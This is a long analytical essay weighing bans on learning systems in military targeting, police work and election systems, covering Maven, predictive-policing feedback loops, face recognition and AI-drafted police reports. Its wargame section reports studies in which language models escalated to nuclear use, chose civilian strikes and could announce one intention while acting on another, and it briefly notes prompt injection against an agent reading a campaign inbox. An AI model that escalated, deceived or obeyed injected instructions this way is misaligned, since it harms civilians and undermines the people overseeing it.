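The learning systems inside Maven account for only part of its benefit. Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. If that is even roughly right, software that only put the data on one map would free most of an analyst's day. The command responsible for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into Maven by 2024, and ordinary programs can do much of that work. A commander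 who banned learning systems could therefore keep part of the gain, but would lose the program that searches images before analysts do.

An anonymous official at the US agency for satellite intelligence estimated what the learning systems alone contributed to targeting, though only in terms of speed. In Katrina Manson's book on Maven, which CSIS cites, the official credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with a further fivefold increase.

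Army leaders want to move faster still, with a goal of a thousand good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, which leaves at most 72 seconds for each. The corps told C4ISRNET that it could already complete a "target pass" in under a minute. An officer can confirm in 72 seconds that a yellow box contains a launcher, but hardly has time to find out who lives next door.

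### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. That pre-Maven baseline looks low, because on 21 March 2003 General Richard Myers announced that the coalition would hit several hundred targets in Iraq "over the coming hours".

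The number of targets also depends on much besides software. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*, relaying a Washington Post report, states that American forces launched about 900 missiles in the first 12 hours. They could not have struck so much without those missiles, whatever targeting program they used. Planners had presumably chosen many of the targets before the war. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on how the system had performed. The public therefore has no figure for how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong.

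By the end of the first month the number of targets had reached 13,000, or about 430 a day. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do. Iran's continued attacks are weak evidence against Maven, because a war can continue for reasons no staff tool could fix, but they are a good reason not to treat the number of targets as the benefit.

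The worst known mistake of the campaign was the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, cites the Pentagon's preliminary finding that an American cruise missile probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings said the coordinates were out of date. Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

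Nothing in the preliminary findings attributes the school strike to a learning system, and staff working by hand could have used the same old coordinates. A model might have helped by comparing pictures from different years and flagging the new wall. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A faster process is dangerous because it passes along outdated coordinates as quickly as correct ones and leaves less time for anyone to look at a recent photograph before launch. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the administration had cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths.

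### Ten questions about antennas

Dantas and colleagues measured accuracy as well as speed in a very small test. Four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force answered ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas, using only the manual. The offline assistant then took the same test by itself, on a computer with a laptop graphics card.

| Who took the test | Correct answers | Minutes |
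|---|---|---|
| Three of the analysts | 10 each | 23, 26 and 42 |
| The fourth analyst | 8 | 15 |
| Assistant, giving only the letter of its answer | 8 | 7.1 |
| Assistant, giving a short justification | 8 | 20.3 |

The assistant matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, though Dantas and colleagues write that it matched the human score. The analysts averaged 9.5. The assistant was much faster when it gave only a letter, but an analyst needs the justification to check the answer, and writing it used up most of the time saved. A smaller model finished in half a minute and got seven right, but it got only five right when it had to justify its answers.

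No analyst used the assistant, so the test can't show whether it would make analysts faster or more accurate. The researchers plan to test that next. The four analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7, which is a reason to want help but doesn't show that the assistant provides it.

Summarising may suit language models better. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook and a mission report and thought it summarised both well. They judged the summaries themselves, without a scoring system or a comparison with a human writer. When they repeated a conversation about possible military uses on another day, Copilot gave different suggestions.

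### What staff lose behind the barrier

The American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems, a twelvefold difference. This is one person's estimate, and the official named no particular task. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved since then, but users' impressions still cannot replace timed measurements.

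Even if the official's estimate is right, an air gap did not cause the delay, because GenAI.mil is a connected platform. The Pentagon could add the missing agents and inbox access without opening any secret network, if it accepted the risk of agents acting on strangers' messages.

Staff also report gains from more routine work. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own tools inside Maven to combine records of personnel, equipment and property. Its leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work and make it easier to stay ready to deploy anywhere within 18 hours. This is again the users' own judgement, but it is plausible because the soldiers know which lists they used to compile by hand.

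Marines in the field, like the Navy's ships, cannot count on a link to a distant data centre. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps is looking for ways around this. One candidate is software from the company Ditto, which lets devices pass data directly to each other by Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or radio, with no central server. The company announced in July that the Marines would evaluate it, according to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* (2026). The software would keep a model supplied with reports, but somebody in the unit would still have to carry a computer able to run the model.

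Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, describes an invented scenario in which Ukraine launches 800 drones that depend on Western cloud services. Russian jamming cuts the link 18 minutes later, and the drones keep following their old instructions while the Russian guns move away. The dependence on a remote link is real. A unit that had never used a model would lose nothing when the link failed, provided its soldiers could coordinate an attack some other way.

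### Language models in charge of imaginary wars

Researchers have mostly studied what language models get wrong in command by having them run countries in a simulated crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and a few runs ended in nuclear attack. The models are now old, and the most violent, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, is one that no careful army would put in a headquarters.

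In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model could choose from many actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one intention while acting on another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, although full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever gave in, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. That result is especially relevant to military staffs because real crises come with deadlines.

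*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, looks at the choice of targets. Drinkall adapted Rivera's design to six countries fighting an air war and ran it 30 times for each of three models. Each turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on plainly civilian places, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were on places with both civilian and military uses, such as a power plant.

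| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 |

The models had up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices in each run. Llama therefore chose a civilian target in roughly 1 choice in 73, and Gemini in about 1 in 280. With so few runs, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. Drinkall also gave each civilian or mixed-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. Expected deaths per chosen strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves well in a short test might therefore behave worse in a long planning session.

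Drinkall points out that the list of 30 actions may have encouraged violence, since half of them were strikes. He also had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed significantly on individual actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling the models that a player was a pacifist made little difference to their choices. So models do not simply reproduce what experts would do, though the experts were also playing a game and might act differently in a real crisis.

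None of these studies tests a staff tool. Their models decide for a whole country, and nobody reviews a suggested strike before it happens, whereas an officer in a headquarters would see "civilian hospital" on a target list and cross it out. The simulations are useful for comparing models, and they give an army good reason to test a new model before replacing the old one, but they can't show how often a staff would fail to catch bad advice. The public has little else to go on. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that armies disclose few evaluations of software that drafts whole plans. A fairer test would have officers plan the same operation with and without the tool, with a few errors planted in its advice, and count how many errors they catch.

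### When people agree with the machine

After the Iran campaign, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Experiments suggest that this is hard even for experienced people. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false computer warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there.

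Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries could identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers are like the participants, a short introductory course could make them more likely to accept an AI system's wrong identification than no course at all. However, most of the participants were ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

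Mistakes of this kind killed people in the Iraq war of 2003. The US Army's Patriot batteries were watching for enemy missiles, using software to classify whatever their radar detected. On 23 March one battery's software labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the jet's identification signal had probably failed and that the software's definition of such a missile was too broad. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot.

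A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust it. The crews also had good reason to hurry, because waiting to be sure might have let a missile through. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

The Patriot's classifier followed rules that people had written, so a ban on learning systems would not have saved the three men. More time, better communications and a second source of information might have. The case is still a reason for caution about learning systems, because the inquiry could find the rule that was too broad and engineers could rewrite it. If a trained model had mislabelled the Tornado, nobody could have pointed to a faulty rule. Its developers would have had to retrain it and then check whether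 it had started to mislabel something else.

### Where a ban would cost most

*Stop Saying "AI"* argues that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and the drawbacks of a ban vary just as much from task to task.

| Task | What a ban would cost | What a ban would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling lists of people and equipment | Staff hours, by users' own accounts | Wrong totals, which a clerk can check |
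| Finding an answer in a manual | Probably some minutes per question | Wrong answers, which an analyst can check if the tool cites the page |
| Taking a first look at satellite and drone pictures | Many pictures that nobody would ever see | False labels and missed objects |
| Ranking targets during a campaign | Speed, though fixed rules could do part of the job | The same error in many strikes before anyone notices |
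| Advising leaders in a crisis | Faster drafting of options | Advice that leans towards force when time is short |
| Firing at an incoming missile within seconds | Little, since fixed rules already do this | Little, unless the ban covers all automatic firing |

A ban would do the most harm to the initial screening of imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage, according to CSIS. A model that misses one launcher in ten is still better than having nobody watch, as long as the army doesn't take analysts away from imagery they were already watching. Models also help, to a lesser extent, with compiling lists, where errors do little harm and are easy to find.

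The case for excluding these systems is strongest for advice in a crisis. A cabinet deciding whether to retaliate needs a few options it can trust more than it needs fifty in a minute. The simulations are imperfect, but they are the main public evidence on how language models behave as crisis advisers, and the models performed poorly. Tired human advisers have also recommended terrible things, which is a reason to test the tools against human advisers before a crisis and to leave them out until somebody has.

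Using a model to rank targets is harder to judge, because both the benefit and the danger come from speed. An army could keep the model but strike only as fast as its people can properly check the targets. Suppose a proper check, with recent pictures and a list of nearby schools and hospitals, takes two people half an hour (an invented figure). At the Iran campaign's pace of about 430 targets a day, the checks would take about 36 people working 12-hour shifts. An army that had cut a cell from 2,000 people to 20 could easily spare that many.

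## Police networks

Police networks have to stay more open to the public than command networks do, but learning systems can cause some harm in policing without any outsider's involvement. Officers patrol where a forecast predicts crime and record crimes where they patrol, and those records train the next forecast.

### How police protect their records

In the United States, the FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024) sets the rules for protecting criminal justice information, such as fingerprints and criminal histories. A department may connect to outside networks only through managed points such as firewalls and gateways, and it must limit the number of connections. Boundary devices must block all traffic that the department has not approved. The policy therefore relies on segmentation, and a department can comply without an air gap. A cloud company may not use metadata from the records for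 advertising or other commercial purposes. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) explains that the policy applies to contractors and private companies with access as well as to police.

Police use air gaps for backups. The Texas Department of Public Safety advises agencies to keep offline copies that ransomware on the working network cannot reach.

California's summary of the June 2026 changes to the FBI policy lists none about AI. A police chief who wanted to exclude learning systems could still use an older control in the policy that allows only authorised software to run. This control would not stop an officer from pasting a witness statement into a chatbot on a personal phone. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that some officers already use public AI tools.

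European police share alerts about wanted people, missing people and stolen property through the Schengen Information System. Its central computers in Strasbourg exchange data with national systems over a dedicated encrypted network. An officer in Lisbon who checks a passport sees whether another country has issued an alert and what to do about it. A special office in each country handles requests for background information. The system's rules protect records from outsiders, but a police department could follow them fully and still train a crime-forecasting system on its own arrest records.

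Police already use learning systems for several tasks. Government Technology describes software that sorts 911 calls by urgency and drafts police reports. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and crime forecasting ranks places or people by risk. A face recognition model can go unchanged for months, but departments usually keep retraining forecasting models on new records.

### How a forecast can feed itself

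Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to describe the problem. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to patrol the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a patrol there slightly more likely the next day.

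Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in area A and 11 per cent of the time in area B. The researchers wanted to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would send 11 out of every 21 patrols, or 52.4 per cent, to B. They prove that the urn model instead eventually sends practically every patrol to B.

A larger force shows how the drift works. Say it sends out 3,000 patrols a month, divided according to the previous month's records. In the first month each district gets 1,500 patrols, and officers record 150 crimes in A and 165 in B. In the second month B therefore gets 1,571 patrols and A gets 1,429, and officers record about 173 crimes in B and 143 in A. Crime has not changed, but the gap in the records has nearly doubled. After *n* months,

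B's records ÷ A's records = 1.1ⁿ

How fast this happens depends on how long old records stay in the forecast. The last column below assumes that the force keeps every record and started with 100 records for each district.

| Time | B's share of patrols, using only last month's records | B's share of patrols, using all records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 76% | 57% |
| 2 years | 91% | 59% |
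| 4 years | 99% | 60% |

The proof describes long-run behavior, which could take centuries to appear if a forecast keeps old records for a long time. But real forecasts usually drop old records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a forecasting program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used, they trained it on the previous 180 days of data.

If the two districts have the same amount of crime, the old records matter even more. A force that starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B will, on average, keep sending 60 per cent of its patrols to A. It never learns that the districts are alike, because it collects most of its new evidence in A.

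The researchers also ran the urn model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The area with the most police records had 609 past incidents, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug use incidents at 3.69 and 2.36, so the first area had 87 times the records but only about 1.6 times the drug use. In proportion to drug use, it should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. When the model counted only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol there.

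Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports are given half the weight in the example of A and B, the researchers' formula gives B a final share of 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. The danger is therefore much greater for drug possession, which officers mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims mostly report. This reasoning assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that they do not.

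### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of discovered crimes before making the forecast, and discarding a larger share from districts that police visit more often. Suppose district B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and district A gets the rest, and officers find 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The department keeps each B record with a probability of 10 per cent, which is A's share of the patrols, and each A record with a probability of 90 per cent, which is B's share. That leaves about 9.9 records for B and 9 for A, which is the true ratio of 1.1 to 1.

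In the simulations, the corrected urns settled near the true crime rates. PredPol's forecasts also improved but stayed noisy. A department can make the correction without access to the program's inner workings, because the correction only filters the input. But it discards most of what officers found, 90 records out of 109 in this example. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people in B more aggressively, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

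An air gap does not stop this loop, because the patrols, the records and the forecast are all inside the department. Every figure in the table would be the same on a network with no outside connection. Disconnection could make the drift worse if it kept out residents' reports, which limit the drift.

Excluding the forecast breaks the loop at the point where records determine patrols, as long as nobody recreates the loop by hand. The formula in the example is simple enough for a spreadsheet, and a commander who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last month creates the same loop without a learning system. A ban on learning systems therefore has to come with another way of assigning patrols, such as using residents' reports or setting a fixed minimum for each district.

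The digital-rights group EFF, which published Eckersley's paper on military AI, would keep computers out of some decisions altogether, including those about a person's freedom. But it wants governments to regulate uses of AI rather than ban the technology.

### Trials of crime forecasting

The best-known evidence in favour of forecasting comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. Patrols received maps of likely spots for burglary, car theft and theft from cars, made on some days by the program that became PredPol and on others by a human analyst. At average levels of patrolling, the program's maps were associated with a 7.4 per cent fall in these crimes, while the analysts' maps had no reliable effect. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol.

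In a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND compared police districts that used crime forecasts with districts that did not. In 2014 it reported no statistically reliable difference in property crime. Commanders had not followed the programme consistently, so the trial is better evidence of how departments use forecasts than of how good the forecasts are.

These results do not contradict the urn model, because the Los Angeles trial dealt with crimes that victims usually report, where feedback is weakest, and measured crime over months rather than years of retraining. A department could reasonably use a burglary forecast based on residents' reports but refuse a drug crime forecast based on arrests.

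### Faces in the street

London's Metropolitan Police offers the strongest police case for keeping a learning system. According to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, live face recognition has helped the force arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. Cameras compare each passing face with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, and the system then deletes the passer-by's data. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the programme, said it identified a convicted paedophile, now back in prison, as he walked hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl.

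Most such arrests do not identify an unknown culprit, because the police already knew whom they wanted, but finding people is a large part of police work. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police fixed 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them in six months and that police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. In Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*, the force says that the cameras halved the time taken to find a wanted person compared with its camera vans. It also credits them with a 12 per cent fall in local crime, but that is weak evidence of their effect unless crime fell less in similar areas without cameras.

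Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout* reports that a British Transport Police trial of the same technology at London stations cost more than £320,000 and produced one false alert and no arrests. The group campaigns against the technology, but these are the pilot's own figures. They suggest that the benefit depends heavily on where police put the cameras and who is on the watchlist.

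The London system makes few false alerts. Chiswick counted 10 among more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. The force's annual report recorded 2,077 alerts in total that year, so roughly 1 in 200 was wrong. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, but they are a good reason to keep counting. The number of false alerts also does not show how many wanted people the system missed. In a 2023 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, it recognised about 89 per cent of the people on its watchlist at the recommended setting.

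Chiswick says that a false alert has never led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch says police arrested a 59-year-old roofer after face recognition cameras wrongly matched him to a man who had stolen £300 of furniture. Both claims can be true only if that match came from outside the force's live system. In another case, the cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the programme in court and lost in April 2026.

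Some objections would remain even if the cameras were more accurate. In May 2026 the force used them at a protest for the first time, an anti-immigration march. A perfectly accurate camera would identify marchers more efficiently and with fewer officers who might refuse an order to do so. Forethought wants to preserve officers' ability to refuse as a check on government power. An air gap would protect the watchlist from hackers without limiting whom the police put on it.

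### Emergency calls

Police and suppliers also hope that learning systems will speed up emergency response. If software takes calls about parked cars and lost wallets, for example, a dispatcher can answer a robbery call sooner. This is plausible, but answering a call sooner does not always mean help arrives sooner, and careful trials are rare.

Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested a program that analyses calls to Copenhagen's ambulance dispatchers for signs of cardiac arrest. In their 2021 trial, dispatchers saw its warnings for a random half of the calls it flagged. They recognised 93.1 per cent of the real cardiac arrests when they saw a warning and 90.5 per cent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier study on recorded calls, the program had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had. A good model does not help much if staff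 would have noticed the problem anyway or don't act on its warnings.

### Reports that officers did not write

A police report can determine whether a prosecutor charges someone. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, uses the audio from an officer's camera to draft a report, which the officer corrects and signs. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* cites Axon's claims that 600 American departments use it and that it has saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports. The claimed saving, about half an hour per report, comes from customer surveys.

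*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 officers in a medium-sized department. Officers who used Draft One finished their reports no faster than those who did not, though 48 per cent of the users later said it had saved them time. Adams told KQED that the trial covered only one agency and one outcome at one point in time. The software has also had two years to improve since. The trial is still much better evidence than a customer survey.

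In a later study, 92 supervisors judged the quality of reports from the trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write, and they could not reliably tell. They found no overall difference in quality, but Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) notes that they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. The supervisors had not been at the scenes, so they were judging how accurate the reports seemed. They approved both kinds equally often, so ordinary review might not catch the difference.

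*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a serious error from an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The draft claimed that a person with a hidden gun had earlier threatened a woman's life. On the recording, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake, but a less careful one might have signed the draft. The false threat would then have entered the official record, where a later risk forecast could count it against the person with the gun.

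Axon tries to keep officers alert by inserting deliberate mistakes for them to find. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a draft in which a suspect's alibi involves a "time loop". An officer can spot that without watching the video, so it is a poor test of whether they would catch a believable mistake such as the invented threat. In Warren, Michigan, officers have to write only 10 per cent of each report themselves. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that officers may check the first few drafts carefully and then stop, a form of automation bias. In court, the officer has to explain every sentence, including those the software wrote.

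Some police leaders are satisfied with AI tools that help officers write reports. The chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office, a branch of the US Justice Department, that his officers began using one for minor incidents in January 2024. After prosecutors praised the reports, he extended its use to all cases, including a sexual assault. In King County, Washington, prosecutors refuse reports written with AI help because the software has confused witnesses' names and added officers who were not there. No law bans these reports, but the refusal has the same effect because police have little use for reports that prosecutors will not accept.

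### Bans and the ways around them

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law permitting such use. A court or independent authority must also approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. London's routine scans against a list of 17,000 people would be hard to fit within these exceptions.

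The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. It allows software that helps a human assess someone based on facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places mostly fall outside the ban, so a European police force could still create the feedback loop described by the urn model.

The AI Act's rules for searching recorded footage are looser than those for live cameras, which can lead to disputes. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the Act. Whether it did depends partly on how soon after filming the police run the search, although the delay makes little difference to the person identified.

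Britain has no law specifically on live face recognition. The Home Office opened a consultation on one in December 2025. In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police was preparing to extend the Croydon approach to the West End, although campaigners were still asking it to wait for Parliament.

American states have mostly required disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they used AI to help write a report and to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a Texas law that requires agencies, including police, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps people talking to a chatbot, but not residents whose district gets extra patrols because of a forecast.

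Several American cities have banned police from using particular AI tools. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. The ban was fairly easy to adopt because the police chief had suspended the software three years earlier. San Francisco banned police face recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post found in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other agencies at least five times to run searches for them.

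New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to request searches in violent crime cases. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private camera network run by a local non-profit, which the city's rules did not allow. The police superintendent had paused the alerts that April. The software was never on the department's network, so an air gap would not have prevented its use, nor would an inspection of police computers have found it. An effective police ban has to cover the results officers receive from others as well as the software they run themselves.

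## Election systems and political messaging

A ban on learning systems would be easy to apply to ballot scanners, which don't need a network. It would be harder to apply in election and campaign offices, where staff mostly use ordinary connected computers, and close to impossible on the public platforms where candidates seek votes.

### Counting the votes

American vote counting comes close to the isolation that Vaughan wants for power grids. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines VVSG 2.0* (2021) require an air gap between the voting system and every other election system. The voting system is the equipment that sets up ballots, records and counts votes, and reports the totals. Electronic pollbooks, which poll workers use to check in voters, are not part of it because they often exchange data with a registration database. Howell (2020), in *VVSG 2.0 Security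 Requirements Overview*, explained to the commission that an external connection would let someone attack the machines from anywhere in the world. The machines must also be unable to broadcast a wireless network. Voters with Bluetooth hearing aids can still connect them through an adapter plugged into the headphone jack.

The Election Assistance Commission adopted the federal guidelines on 10 February 2021, according to its *Major Updates of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0*, but each state decides whether to follow them. The commission certified the first system under them only in 2025, so many voters still use machines built to older standards. Some states have stricter rules. StateScoop's *Ohio takes tougher line on election tech wireless connectivity* reports that Ohio bans wireless hardware from voting machines, while the federal guidelines allow a machine to contain a radio.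 California's *Elections Code section 19205* forbids any connection to the internet, "directly or indirectly, at any time".

These rules keep outsiders away from the machines, but they do not ban learning systems. A frozen model that read the handwriting on write-in votes could probably meet them. An adaptive system would fit these rules as badly as it fits the nuclear rules, because the commission certifies a particular version of the software and officials must be able to confirm that their machines run it. Howell adds that machines must check that an update is authentic before accepting it.

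The guidelines also require "software independence", which means that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Most systems achieve this with paper ballots that people can check by hand. Suppose a scanner gives 2 per cent of the ballots to the wrong candidate. If officials compare 200 randomly chosen paper ballots with the scanner's record of each one, the chance that they find at least one error is

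1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or about 98 per cent

Checking a scanner's count against the paper ballots works equally well whether the fault came from a hacker, a programmer or a badly trained model. The ballots make a learning system in a scanner much less dangerous, whereas a president with ten minutes to judge a missile warning has no such record to consult. Even so, banning learning systems from scanners would sacrifice almost nothing, since ordinary software counts filled-in ovals perfectly well.

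### How the totals leave the building

The public wants results on election night, so the totals have to get from an isolated machine to a website. CIS (2019), a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes the reporting systems that receive the totals and publish them online. VVSG 2.0 requires an air gap between those systems and the isolated machine, so someone has to carry the totals across on a disc or drive.

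Election staff disagree with some security advice about which storage media to carry to voting machines. The equipment maker VotingWorks blocks its machines from connecting to any network, according to its page *Networking*. Officials set up the machines with digitally signed files on USB drives, according to another page of its documentation. Advice on NIST's website warns against using USB drives with voting equipment because Stuxnet spread on them, and recommends write-once discs instead. Signing the files doesn't protect a computer from malicious code elsewhere on the drive.

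A false vote total on a website can do harm before anyone corrects it, even though it cannot change the paper ballots. In 2014 hackers planted a false presidential result in the computers of Ukraine's election commission. Staff removed it shortly before it would have appeared online, but Russian state television broadcast the false figures anyway.

Some ballots also travel over the internet. OSET Foundation's *The Internet and Elections* (2019) describes states that accept ballots from military and overseas voters by e-mail, fax, app or web page. These systems do not need federal certification, and the air gap around the scanners does not protect a ballot on its way to the election office.

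### Election offices and campaign staff

Voter registration databases have to stay connected to the internet because voters move house and register online. Russian military intelligence used that connection in 2016 to break into the Illinois voter database and copy records. The hackers did not need a learning system, and a ban on AI in the election office would not have stopped them.

Some election offices use learning systems to check signatures on postal ballots. In 2020 Clark County, Nevada, used a machine that accepted about 30 per cent of signatures by itself and left the rest to staff. The machine therefore did not reject any ballots by itself, which matters for voters whose handwriting has changed with age or illness. It could still accept a forgery, so a careful office would have staff recheck a random sample of the signatures it accepted.

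Official guidance has dealt more with fake messages than with which software election offices may run. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes an "AI toolkit" from the Election Assistance Commission with tips for communicating with voters when fabricated material circulates. Offices may have less help with their own security. WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) reports experts' concern that the Trump administration had rolled back federal security programmes before the midterms.

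Campaigns have adopted AI quickly. WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) cites a survey in which 59 per cent of American political consultants used AI tools at least weekly, often to brainstorm marketing material. But the best-known campaign breaches relied on tricking people. In 2016, Russian hackers used a fake security warning to get into the e-mail of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and in 2024, Iranian hackers stole documents from Donald Trump's campaign.

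If a campaign connected an AI agent to its inbox, any stranger could try prompt injection by e-mail. The campaign could avoid most of that risk by keeping agents away from its inbox and donor list, and it could still use a chatbot to draft leaflets. An isolated model would better protect the campaign's plans, but few local campaigns have anyone to run one.

Election offices also have to deal with errors made by systems they don't control. In summer 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for getting on the presidential ballot had passed in several states, an error that no air gap in a state election office could have prevented. Five secretaries of state complained to the company, which later directed users with election questions to an official website.

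### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

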